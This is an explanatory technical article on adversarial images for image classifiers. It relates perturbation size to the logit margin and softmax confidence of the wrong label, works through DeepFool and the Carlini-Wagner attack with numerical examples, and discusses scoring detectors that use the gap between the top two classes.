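# Perturbation size and prediction confidence in adversarial images, and detection by the gap between the top two classes

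## Class scores, confidence and two kinds of attack

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that an image classifier gives it the wrong label. The change can be too faint for a person to see. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first described such images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and researchers have since proposed many defences. Some change the classifier, while others add a detector, which is a separate check on whether to trust the classifier's answer for each picture. A detector would need the least computation if it used only the scores that the classifier already produces, but it could work only if those scores differ between altered and ordinary pictures. Whether they differ depends on how the attacker altered the picture and at what point the attacker stopped.

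### From pixels to probabilities

A greyscale picture enters a neural network as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour picture has three numbers per pixel. The network passes the list through successive layers. Each layer multiplies its input by learned weights and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one raw number for each class, called a logit, which can take any value. The network predicts the class with the highest logit.

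A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If zₖ is the logit of class k, its probability is

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all classes j. Exponentials are always positive, so every result lies between 0 and 1, and the results add up to 1. The probability of the predicted class is the classifier's confidence. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, list it alongside several rival measures, two of which matter here. The logit margin, m, is the highest logit minus the second highest. Subtracting the second-highest probability from the highest gives the corresponding gap between probabilities. "Top-two gap" can mean either difference, so a statement about a small gap has to name its scale.

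A classifier with three classes might produce logits of 5, 4 and 1. The exponentials are 148.4, 54.6 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.721, 0.265 and 0.013. Confidence is 72%. The gap between the top two classes is 1 in logits and 0.456 in probabilities.

A short calculation connects the two scales. Both of the top probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels when one divides the first by the second:

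p₁ / p₂ = e^(z₁) / e^(z₂) = e^m

This holds however many other classes there are. If the other classes carry almost no weight, then p₁ + p₂ = 1 as well, and the two equations together give p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)). The gap between the probabilities is then

p₁ − p₂ = (e^m − 1) / (e^m + 1) = tanh(m/2)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that levels off at 1.

| Logit margin m | Ratio p₁/p₂ = e^m | Confidence p₁ | Runner-up p₂ | Probability gap tanh(m/2) |
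|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.462 |
| 4 | 54.6 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.964 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.9999 |

When the remaining classes have total probability R, the gap shrinks to (1 − R) tanh(m/2). In the three-class example R is 0.013, so the gap is 0.456 rather than the 0.462 in the table.

The lower rows show how strongly softmax compresses large margins. Between m = 4 and m = 10, the ratio grows about four-hundredfold while confidence rises by less than two percentage points. In 32-bit arithmetic, confidence rounds to exactly 1 at a margin of about 17, so it cannot show any further increase. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem, 2018) describes three altered versions of an arctic fox photograph that ResNet-50, a widely used image network, labelled "radio", each with a confidence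 of 1. Their top logits were roughly 100, 500 and 4,000, whereas the highest logit for the genuine photographs in the validation set of ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes, was about 52. The probabilities do not distinguish the three altered pictures from one another or from a very clear photograph of a radio, even though their logits are far outside the normal range.

### What a confidence figure is worth

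A classifier is called calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Many classifiers are not calibrated. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) report in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. Overconfidence was long the standard complaint about classifiers, but it no longer describes the field well. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that newer networks such as ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT are underconfident on pictures like those they trained on. ConvNeXt labelled 86.2% of ImageNet pictures correctly, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 9.4 percentage points.

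Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single constant (the temperature) before softmax, cut ConvNeXt's mismatch to 0.016. The division never changes a label, because the highest logit stays the highest, but it can change every confidence score substantially. A network's apparent certainty therefore depends partly on the scale of its logits.

The same division multiplies every logit margin by one factor, so it doesn't change the order of pictures ranked by margin. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) favors margins on raw logits for this reason. With more than two classes, the division can change the order of pictures ranked by probability gap. Suppose a ten-class network gives picture A a top logit of 2 and all nine other classes a logit of 0, while picture B has a margin of 1 over a single rival and negligible probability for the other eight classes. A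 has the larger margin, but its nine rivals together take more than half the probability. Its probability gap is therefore 0.39, against 0.46 for B, and B looks like the safer prediction. Doubling all the logits changes the gaps to 0.84 for A and 0.76 for B, which reverses the order without changing the network's labels.

The disagreement disappears when the top two classes hold nearly all the probability. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) derives the matching result for classifiers that withhold doubtful answers. If such a classifier is calibrated, confidence is the best possible score for choosing which answers to withhold, and the logit margin is equally good as long as the classes from third place down have far less probability than the runner-up. Cattelan and Silva trace the use of the logit margin for this purpose to a system that Yann LeCun and colleagues described in 1990. These results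 concern a classifier's ordinary mistakes, not pictures made by an attacker who can choose what scores they get.

### The size of a perturbation

The perturbation is the difference between the altered picture and the original at each pixel value, and its size is the length of that difference under some norm. The two most common norms in the literature are L2 and L-infinity. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two pictures, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute difference in any single pixel value.

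An example picture has four pixels, with values 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90. One attacker shifts every pixel by 0.03, some up and some down. The L2 size of this change is √(4 × 0.03²) = 0.06, and its L-infinity size is 0.03. Another attacker raises only the third pixel, from 0.70 to 0.76. This change has the same L2 size, but its L-infinity size is 0.06, twice that of the first.

Digital pictures commonly store each value in 8 bits, so the smallest possible step is 1/255 of the full range. A common limit in experiments is an L-infinity size of 8/255, or eight such steps per value. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* why such small changes can fool a classifier. The L-infinity size does not grow with the number of pixels, but the combined effect of many coordinated small changes on a logit does. The L2 size also grows with the picture.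 Shifting every value by 8/255 gives an L2 size of 1.74 in a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of the CIFAR-10 test set, and about 12.2 at 224 by 224 pixels. A perturbation size therefore means little without its norm and the picture's dimensions. Neither norm matches human eyesight exactly, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

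### The decision boundary and the two kinds of attack

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. There, the logit margin and the gap between the top two probabilities are both zero. Confidence is 50% if those two classes hold all the probability, and lower if other classes hold some. Logits vary continuously with pixel values, so a gradual alteration that changes the label must pass through a tie, and the new label's margin starts from zero.

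An attacker may want both a small perturbation and a confident error, but these goals conflict. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) write the task as jointly minimising the perturbation size and a loss that falls as the error becomes more confident. Lowering the loss requires larger perturbations, so keeping perturbations small makes the errors less confident. Most attacks fix one of the two quantities and optimise the other.

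A minimal-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. With x for the original picture, y for its correct label and δ for the perturbation, the attacker solves

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to label(x + δ) ≠ y

and keeps all pixel values between 0 and 1. Szegedy and colleagues used this form in 2013, with the L2 norm and a wrong label chosen in advance. A fixed-budget attack reverses the roles. The attacker sets a maximum size ε, the budget, and makes the error as strong as possible within it:

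maximise error(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The error can be the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the correct class's logit. This second problem does not require the attacker to stop when the label changes. According to *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022), such attacks typically finish on the edge of the permitted region, where the perturbation is as large as allowed.

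The names for these attacks vary, and some are misleading. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack*, call minimal-norm attacks "zero-confidence" because the altered pictures usually lie right on the decision boundary. The margin there is zero, but softmax confidence is still around 50% when two classes share the probability. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) uses "maximum-confidence" for fixed-budget attacks, while *Alternating Objectives* uses "minimum-confidence". Both names describe the same procedure, but the first refers to confidence in the wrong label and the second to confidence in the right one.

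In practice, minimal-norm attacks only approximate the smallest perturbation, because no formula gives it for a neural network and attackers have to search step by step. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) stress in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the size found this way is an upper bound on the true minimum. Attackers also commonly require the wrong class to lead slightly, to make sure the image has crossed the boundary, so the final margin is small but not exactly zero. Fixed-budget attacks can fail on a picture that lies further than ε from any boundary, but they are still the usual way to measure robustness. RobustBench, a standard ranking of attack-resistant classifiers, uses a set of four attacks called AutoAttack at one budget per norm. Scionis and colleagues found that other L2 budgets moved 17 CIFAR-10 defences by five or more places in the ranking.

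The first question is whether a larger perturbation always means a more confident wrong answer. The definitions imply that it does not, because a picture deep inside its class may need a large perturbation just to reach a tie, while a picture close to the boundary may be confidently mislabelled after a small one. The second question is whether low confidence can expose a picture that came from a minimal-norm attack. Answering this requires agreed measures of detection success.

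### How to score a detector

A detector of adversarial images gives each picture a suspicion score and flags those whose score exceeds a threshold. If small gaps are suspicious, the score can be the gap with its sign reversed. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of attacked pictures that the detector flags. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calculates this rate using only attacks that changed the label. The false positive rate is the share of unaltered pictures that the detector flags. Neither rate is very informative alone, because a detector that flags every picture has a rate of 100% on both.

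A threshold can be chosen using only clean pictures, as Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) do in *A Few Large Shifts*. With 999 clean scores in ascending order and a target false positive rate of 1%, their formula sets the threshold at the 990th score, so that nine scores lie above it.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked picture gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a smaller probability gap counts as more suspicious, and three attacked pictures have gaps of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.99 while three clean ones have gaps of 0.06, 0.80 and 0.97. The attacked picture has the smaller gap in five of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 5/9, or 0.56. If all three attacked pictures had gaps of 0.99, the AUROC would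 be 0. A value below 0.5 means that the detector generally gives clean pictures more suspicious scores than attacked ones.

AUROC depends only on how a score ranks examples, so a score can have a high AUROC even if its absolute values are a poor guide. In a test with no attacker, Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 80% on the pictures it got wrong, but ranking by confidence still separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.93.

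A detector with a high AUROC can still be unusable in practice, because a few clean pictures with very suspicious scores barely affect the average over pairs but force the threshold up once someone sets a limit on false alarms. *NeuroTrace* (2026), which describes a detector that examines a network's internal activity, therefore also gives the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate. Even a 1% rate can produce too many false alarms. In *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026), a study of attacks on a surgical robot, the monitor makes 15,850 decisions per hour of surgery, so at that rate it would raise about 158 false alarms in every hour without an attack.

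## How the margin changes as a perturbation grows

### Two classes and a straight line

The relation between perturbation size and margin is easiest to work out for a linear classifier with two classes, A and B. Such a classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Subtracting B's logit from A's gives another weighted sum,

d(x) = w·x + b

where w lists the differences between the two classes' weights, one per pixel value, and b is the difference between their constants. The classifier predicts A when d is positive and B when d is negative. The logit margin is d without its sign.

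Suppose an attacker starts from a picture that the classifier correctly labels A and adds a perturbation δ of L2 size s. This changes d by w·δ, which equals s‖w‖cos θ, where θ is the angle between δ and w. The attacker lowers d fastest by moving in exactly the opposite direction to w, where the cosine is −1. If m is the clean margin, meaning the margin of the unaltered picture, then

d = m − s‖w‖

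The margin starts at m, shrinks at the constant rate ‖w‖ as the perturbation size s grows, and reaches zero at s = m/‖w‖. Beyond that size, the wrong class B leads by s‖w‖ − m, so its margin grows at the same rate.

For the four-pixel picture used earlier, with values 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, let the weight differences be −5, 1, 3 and 1, and let b be −1.3. Then d = −1.0 + 0.5 + 2.1 + 0.9 − 1.3 = 1.2, and ‖w‖ = √(25 + 1 + 9 + 1) = 6, so the picture reaches the boundary when the perturbation has size 1.2/6 = 0.2.

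| L2 size | Predicted class | Logit margin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1.2 | 76.9% |
| 0.1 | A | 0.6 | 64.6% |
| 0.2 | tie | 0 | 50.0% |
| 0.3 | B | 0.6 | 64.6% |
| 0.4 | B | 1.2 | 76.9% |
| 0.8 | B | 3.6 | 97.3% |

As the perturbation grows, confidence falls and then rises. At size 0.4, twice the distance to the boundary, the classifier is as confident in the wrong label as it originally was in the right one. The straight path ends at size 0.96, where a pixel first reaches the maximum value of 1.

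An attacker who measures size in L-infinity instead shifts every pixel by ε, each in the direction that lowers d. This lowers d by ε(5 + 1 + 3 + 1) = 10ε, so the label changes at ε = 0.12. The L2 size of that change is 0.24, more than the 0.2 needed along the most direct path. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this method into a general attack, the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. The gradient is the list of rates at which the network's training error changes with each pixel value.

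### Networks that are only roughly linear

Many deep networks behave almost linearly over short distances. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) derives that, in this case, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label is about the clean margin divided by the length of the margin's gradient. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) compared a prediction of this kind with the actual size of the smallest perturbation for every test picture in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The prediction was close for pictures that needed only a small perturbation and less reliable for the others.

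With more than two classes, the gap between the top class and each other class can close at a different rate, so the second-ranked class is not always the first to equal the top class's score. If the second class starts 2 behind and gains 5 per unit of perturbation size, the scores are equal at size 0.4. If a third class starts 3 behind but gains 10 per unit, its score equals the top class's at size 0.3. Cubuk and colleagues found that this was rare. In more than 95% of the successful fast gradient sign attacks they examined, at sizes below 50 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, the class originally ranked second was the first to reach the top class's score.

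Goodfellow and colleagues moved a single image of a 4 much further along one direction and plotted all ten logits. Each logit was nearly piecewise linear in the perturbation size. The image stayed misclassified over a wide range of sizes, and the predictions became extreme at the largest ones. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found a similar crossing in probabilities averaged over many images, with the original class's probability falling and the target class's rising as the attacks proceeded. The choice of optimisation method affected only how fast this happened.

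The margin can change at different rates as the perturbation grows. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023), the output of a small network trained on points in a plane changed fastest near the decision boundary. An image's margin may therefore shrink slowly at first and much faster later. Once the image is misclassified, a larger perturbation in the same direction doesn't always increase the wrong class's margin, because it can move the image into a third class's region. The first wrong class's margin then falls back to zero at a second boundary, where the third class's margin starts to grow.

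### A limit for any network

A more general result needs no assumption that the network is linear, only a limit on how fast its logits can change. The Lipschitz constant, L, is the smallest number for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y. Here f(x) is the network's list of logits, and both lengths are L2 norms. If L is 2, moving a picture by a distance of 0.5 moves its list of logits by at most 1.

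In their 2026 work on certified detection, Zhang and colleagues prove that when a perturbation changes the label,

wrong-class margin ≤ √2 · L · size − clean margin

The proof adds the two margins. Let a be the class the network predicts for the clean picture and b the class it predicts for the altered one. On the clean picture, the logit of a exceeds that of b by at least the clean margin, because b is at best the runner-up. On the altered picture, the logit of b exceeds that of a by at least the wrong-class margin, for the same reason. The sum of the two margins is therefore at most Δb − Δa, where Δa and Δb are the changes the perturbation makes to the two logits.

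It remains to bound that swing. The Lipschitz constant limits the change in the whole list of logits to L·size, so these two changes alone satisfy Δa² + Δb² ≤ (L·size)². For any two numbers,

(Δb − Δa)² = 2(Δa² + Δb²) − (Δa + Δb)²

and the last term only ever reduces the right-hand side. The swing is therefore at most √2·L·size, and subtracting the clean margin gives the result. The worst case is the one in which logit b rises by exactly as much as logit a falls.

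Setting the wrong-class margin to zero gives the smallest perturbation size that could change the label, which is the clean margin divided by √2·L. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) had already proved this bound in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. For L = 2 and a clean margin of 4, no perturbation smaller than 4/2.83 = 1.41 can change the label. The table gives the limits for larger sizes. The last column uses the earlier two-class formula for confidence, since any probability on other classes would only lower the confidence.

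| L2 size | Largest possible wrong-class margin | Largest possible confidence in the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| below 1.41 | label cannot change | – |
| 1.5 | 0.24 | 56.0% |
| 2 | 1.66 | 84.0% |
| 3 | 4.49 | 98.9% |

The linear classifier can reach this limit exactly. If A's logit is half of d and B's is minus half of d, then √2·L equals ‖w‖, and the inequality becomes the straight line derived above. If A's logit is d and B's is always zero, the predictions stay the same, but L is larger by a factor of √2, which loosens the limit by the same factor. For perturbations measured in the L-infinity norm, the √2 becomes 2, and L must use that norm as well.

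### Why size alone does not predict confidence

The inequality sets a maximum wrong-class margin for each perturbation size, but no minimum. In the example with L = 2, a perturbation of size 3 might produce a wrong-class margin of 4.49 or 0.1, or it might not change the label. The same proof with the signs reversed shows that a perturbation of this size could instead raise the right class's lead from 4 to as much as 12.49. The outcome depends on the perturbation's direction and on how steeply the logits change along it.

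A perturbation's effect on the margin depends heavily on its direction. In n dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one is typically about 1/√n in magnitude. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so random noise would typically change a linear classifier's margin by only about 1.8% as much as the most harmful perturbation of the same L2 size. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the figure is about 0.26%. The noise would also increase the margin half of the time.

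Training a classifier on random noise gives it little protection against an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images after randomly raising or lowering each pixel by a fixed amount. The fast gradient sign method still made it misclassify 86.2% of test images, compared with 89.4% for a similar network trained without noise.

A very large perturbation can also keep the correct label if it is in the right direction. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, reversed the usual attack. They took 1,000 ImageNet pictures that four networks labelled correctly and altered them in many small steps, each chosen to make the correct label more likely. People can no longer tell what the altered pictures show. These pictures fall outside the usual definition of an adversarial image because the attacker wants the label to stay the same.

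Nie and colleagues set the perturbation size to 80 on the 0-to-255 scale, ten times the common L-infinity limit of 8. With the two versions of the method that use that norm, the networks kept the correct label for between 64% and 93% of the pictures, and average confidence was between 88% and 96%. A conventional attacker could have used a perturbation of the same size to cause a wrong label, so the size of the change doesn't predict the network's label or its confidence.

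Some of the altered pictures lost their label, including one of a dog that was classified as a "spider web", and the success rate fell as the perturbation size increased from 16 to 80. The search method may explain part of that decline, since one version's success rate on the Inception v3 network rose from 81% to about 97% when it took 400 steps instead of 250. The effect was also specific to the network that guided the alteration. Nie and colleagues showed the pictures to the other three networks, which gave the correct label less than 4% of the time.

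### The difficulty of finding L

Even the ceiling is of little practical use unless someone can calculate L or a proven upper bound on it, which gives a valid but weaker limit. Calculating L exactly is NP-hard, so no known method stays practical in general as networks grow. The usual substitute is to find the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input and multiply these factors. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes this product as arguably the most popular bound for large networks, but potentially far too conservative. The product is usually too high because the layers rarely all receive the inputs they stretch most. If the estimate is too high by a factor of 2 in each of 50 layers, the product is too high by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

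Tsuzuku and colleagues compared their bound with actual attacks on a small network with ordinary training. The bound ruled out perturbations up to a median size of 0.012, while the attacks needed a median of 0.97, about 80 times as much. Most of the gap arose because their value of L was roughly 40 times too large. They estimated that an exact value of L would still have left a factor of about two, because the logits near a given picture do not change as steeply as L allows in every direction. The overall gap shrank to a median factor of 1.72 in a network they trained to keep its Lipschitz bound small relative to its margins.

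The mismatch is far larger in large networks. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Khromov and Singh found that the product bound was about 40 orders of magnitude above the steepest slope they measured on a sample of 200,000 pictures. Their measurement can only underestimate L, since a steeper slope may exist where they did not look. But when they searched a smaller network more thoroughly by blending the pictures with the steepest slopes, the slopes rose by less than a factor of two. They could not calculate an upper bound of this type for vision transformers, another common kind of image network, because the standard attention layers do not have one.

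*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) gives an example in which the simple bound was 3.07 × 10¹⁰, although the slope at the centre of the region under study was 0.0015. With that bound, a clean margin of 10 and a perturbation of only 0.01, the inequality would cap the wrong-class margin at about 430 million, which is too high to be useful because no real picture comes near it.

Tighter bounds exist, but they cover only a limited region or need more computation. The method in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* covers a region around one input, and its bound approaches the slope at the centre as the region shrinks. The resulting limit applies only to perturbations that stay inside the region. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the methods with the strongest guarantees need much more computation than the layer-by-layer product. It also reports that estimates based on sampling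 need less computation and are often close to the true value, but guarantee nothing. Zhang and colleagues, whose detectors rely on the inequality, therefore use either networks designed to have a known L or a local estimate with a weaker guarantee.

### One picture pushed further, or many pictures at their boundaries

The claim that larger perturbations give more confident errors can refer to two comparisons. The first is between perturbations of different sizes applied to the same image. In the linear case, the wrong-class margin grows steadily as the attacker pushes the image further past the decision boundary. The second is between different images, each moved to its own boundary by a minimal-norm attack. Their margins are all close to zero, regardless of how large a perturbation each image needed.

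Four hypothetical images show the difference. Each has a clean margin that shrinks by a constant amount per unit of perturbation.

| Picture | Clean margin | Rate | Size at the boundary | Result at size 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | wrong by 4 |
| Q | 4 | 4 | 1.0 | wrong by 2 |
| R | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | wrong by 8 |
| S | 8 | 4 | 2.0 | still right by 2 |

Suppose an attacker stops as soon as the wrong class leads by 0.2. The final perturbation sizes are 0.55, 1.05, 0.525 and 2.05, almost a fourfold range, but the wrong-class margin is the same in all four pictures. If the top two classes hold nearly all the probability, confidence is about 55% in each case. S needs a large perturbation because the network strongly favored the original label, and the perturbation's size doesn't indicate the network's confidence in the new one.

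An attacker who instead uses a fixed perturbation size of 1.5 gets the most confident error on R, whose margin changes fastest. P and R are equally far from the boundary, but the error on R has twice the margin of the error on P.

Cubuk and colleagues found evidence that the clean margin matters in real networks. They replaced each picture's own rate with the average over the whole data set, so that their estimates differed between pictures only because of the clean gap between the top two logits. The estimates still correlated strongly with the perturbation sizes that the attacks actually needed. Their result also explains how the number of errors grows. Many pictures have small clean margins, and for small perturbations the share of labels that changed rose roughly in proportion to the perturbation size, in networks of very different designs. This share does not measure how confident the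 networks were in their errors.

An average over misclassified pictures can mix changes in each picture's margin with changes in which pictures are included. At size 0.95, only P and R are misclassified, with wrong-class margins of 1.8 and 3.6, an average of 2.7. At size 1.05, their margins rise to 2.2 and 4.4, but Q is now also misclassified, with a margin of 0.2, so the average falls to 2.3. A graph of average margin against perturbation size would slope downwards here, even though the pictures that were already misclassified have become more confidently wrong. Measuring how a larger perturbation affects confidence requires following the same pictures from one size to the next.

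## Where an attack stops, and how confident the wrong answer becomes

An image that has only just crossed the decision boundary is misclassified by a very small margin. Whether that margin grows depends on the attack's stopping rule. DeepFool, a widely used minimal-norm attack, is designed to go only slightly past the boundary. The Carlini-Wagner attack continues until the wrong class leads by an amount the attacker chooses. The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent (PGD) use a fixed perturbation budget, and the final margin is whatever results from it.

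### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, started from the linear case, which has an exact solution, and extended it to networks by repetition. With two classes, let d be the logit of the original class minus the logit of the other. One round of the attack has four steps:

1. Calculate d and its gradient ∇d at the current picture.
2. Assume that d will keep changing at these rates, as it would in a linear classifier.
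3. Move the picture by −d∇d/‖∇d‖², the shortest change that would bring d to zero under this assumption.
4. Check the label. If it has not changed, start again from the new picture.

When the rounds end, the attacker adds up all the moves and multiplies the total by 1.02. Each move aims for the boundary, where the two classes tie, so the multiplier is needed to push the image across it into the wrong class.

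The four-pixel classifier from the previous section has weight differences of −5, 1, 3 and 1, and its example picture has d = 1.2. The squared length of the weights is 36, so the first move is −(1.2/36) times the weights, or roughly +0.167, −0.033, −0.100 and −0.033. This changes the pixel values to 0.367, 0.467, 0.600 and 0.867 and brings d to zero. One round is enough because this classifier is linear. The multiplier lengthens the perturbation from 0.200 to 0.204, and the wrong class then leads by 0.024, with 50.6% confidence.

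The same reasoning holds for any two-class linear classifier. A perturbation that just reaches the boundary reduces the margin to zero, and extending it by 2% gives the wrong class a lead of 2% of the clean image's margin.

| Clean logit margin | Margin after DeepFool | Confidence in the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.024 | 50.6% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 55.0% |
| 50 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 200 | 4 | 98.2% |

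A clean margin of 10, which corresponds to more than 99.99% confidence, therefore becomes a split of about 55% to 45%. The lower rows show that the near-even split also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 20 would not change the altered picture DeepFool produces, because the factor cancels when the method divides d by its slope. But a clean margin of 10 would become 200, and the network would assign the wrong label 98% confidence instead of 55%.

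With more than two classes, DeepFool calculates the distance to the boundary with each rival class by dividing the rival's logit deficit by the length of that deficit's gradient. It then moves towards the nearest boundary. In the earlier example, where the third-ranked class caught up with the original class before the runner-up did, the attack targets the third-ranked class. That class ends up 0.06 ahead of the original one, which is 2% of its starting deficit of 3.

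Real networks are curved, and the direction of the curve strongly affects the final confidence. Suppose the margin starts at 3 and reaches zero at a distance of 1, falling quickly at first and then more slowly, as in 3 − 4s + s² for distance s. Each linear estimate then falls short. DeepFool reaches distances of 0.75, 0.975 and 0.9997 in its first three rounds, and could continue indefinitely without crossing the boundary. After the third round, the multiplier moves the picture to a distance of 1.02, where the wrong class leads by 0.04.

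Now suppose that the margin falls slowly at first and then faster, as in 3 − 2s − s². It still starts at 3 and reaches zero at 1, but the first linear estimate places the boundary at 1.5, which is already well inside the wrong class. DeepFool therefore stops after one round. With the multiplier, the wrong class leads by 2.4, which gives about 92% confidence. The small network that Khromov and Singh studied would tend to produce errors like this, because its output changed fastest near the boundary.

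In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) found that DeepFool typically overshoots the boundary. They ran it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with a ResNet-18 network, then scaled each perturbation down to see when it stopped working. The share of wrong labels dropped sharply only at around 0.9 of the full length, whereas even a slight reduction would have restored the original labels if the attack had ended right at the boundary. For a picture whose boundary lies at 0.9, the perturbation goes about 11% too far, rather than 2%. If the network were linear along that path, a picture with a clean margin of 10 would end with the wrong class 1.1 ahead, at 75% confidence.

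They also found that DeepFool's perturbations often do not meet the boundary at a right angle, as the shortest possible perturbation would. This makes the perturbation larger without making the error more confident, since a picture can take a longer path to the boundary and still end with the two classes tied. Their method adds a step that corrects the direction after the picture has crossed the boundary. It reduced the median L2 size of the perturbation on CIFAR-10 from 0.15 to 0.10, but needed 32 gradient calculations per picture instead of 14.

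Even so, DeepFool usually stops close enough to the boundary that researchers use the length of its perturbation to estimate a picture's distance from it. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues did this throughout the training of several small networks in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020). On average, pictures that the networks mislabelled without any attack were much closer to the boundary than pictures they labelled correctly.

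### The Carlini-Wagner attack and the constant κ

Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker direct control over the final margin. Their L2 attack picks a wrong class t in advance and solves

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where

f(x′) = max( highest other logit − logit of t, −κ )

and c is a positive constant. The first term keeps the perturbation small. In the second term, the difference between the logits is positive while some other class leads, zero at a tie, and negative once t leads. So f falls as t pulls ahead, but only until the lead reaches κ. From then on f stays at −κ, and any further push would increase the first term without reducing the second. The constant κ is therefore the logit margin at which the attack stops trying.

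The role of c is easiest to see in the linear case. Suppose t starts g logits behind and gains a logits per unit of perturbation size. At size s, a small increase adds 2s per unit to the first term and subtracts ca per unit from the second. The attack stops when these rates are equal, at s = ca/2, or when the lead reaches κ, whichever comes first. If c is too small, the picture never crosses the boundary. Once c is at least 2(g + κ)/a², the lead is exactly κ and the perturbation size is (g + κ)/a.

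For the four-pixel picture, g is 1.2 and a is 6:

| κ | L2 size | Logit margin | Confidence in the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 0.367 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 0.533 | 2 | 88.1% |
| 4 | 0.867 | 4 | 98.2% |

The perturbation is 1 + κ/g times the size of the smallest one that reaches the boundary. This picture is close to its boundary in logits, so 98% confidence requires more than four times the minimum. If t had started 10 logits behind, 98% confidence would require only 40% more than the minimum. The more confidently the network labels a picture, therefore, the smaller the proportional increase in perturbation size needed to make the error confident.

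In a real network, a large c can lead to a needlessly large perturbation, an effect the linear calculation leaves out. This happens because the search starts in whatever direction changes the logits fastest and gives little weight to size. Carlini and Wagner tried values of c from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, and above 1 it always succeeded but was less efficient. They therefore searched for the smallest c that works, which gave a perturbation within 5% of the best available one 70% of the time.

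Attack software often calls κ "confidence", which is easy to misread as a percentage. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) defines the parameter as the margin between logits that the attack needs to succeed. A setting of 10 therefore requires the wrong class to be at least 22,026 times as probable as any other, while a setting of 0 requires no lead.

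The formula alone does not guarantee a lead of κ. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes κ as a "best-case stopping criterion". With κ = 4 in the four-pixel example, any c between 0.067 and 0.289 would give the wrong class a lead of less than 4. The picture would be misclassified, but an implementation that requires the full margin would count the attempt as a failure and raise c.

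Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 for their main results, and other researchers often do the same. *EAD* (2017) keeps κ at 0 when comparing the Carlini-Wagner attack with a variant that also penalises the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixel values. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 size was 0.392 for the original attack and 0.613 for one version of the variant, an increase of 56%, although both attacks only had to reach the boundary. The L2 size grew because the variant concentrated the change in fewer pixels, which cut the L1 size from 13.6 to 6.1.

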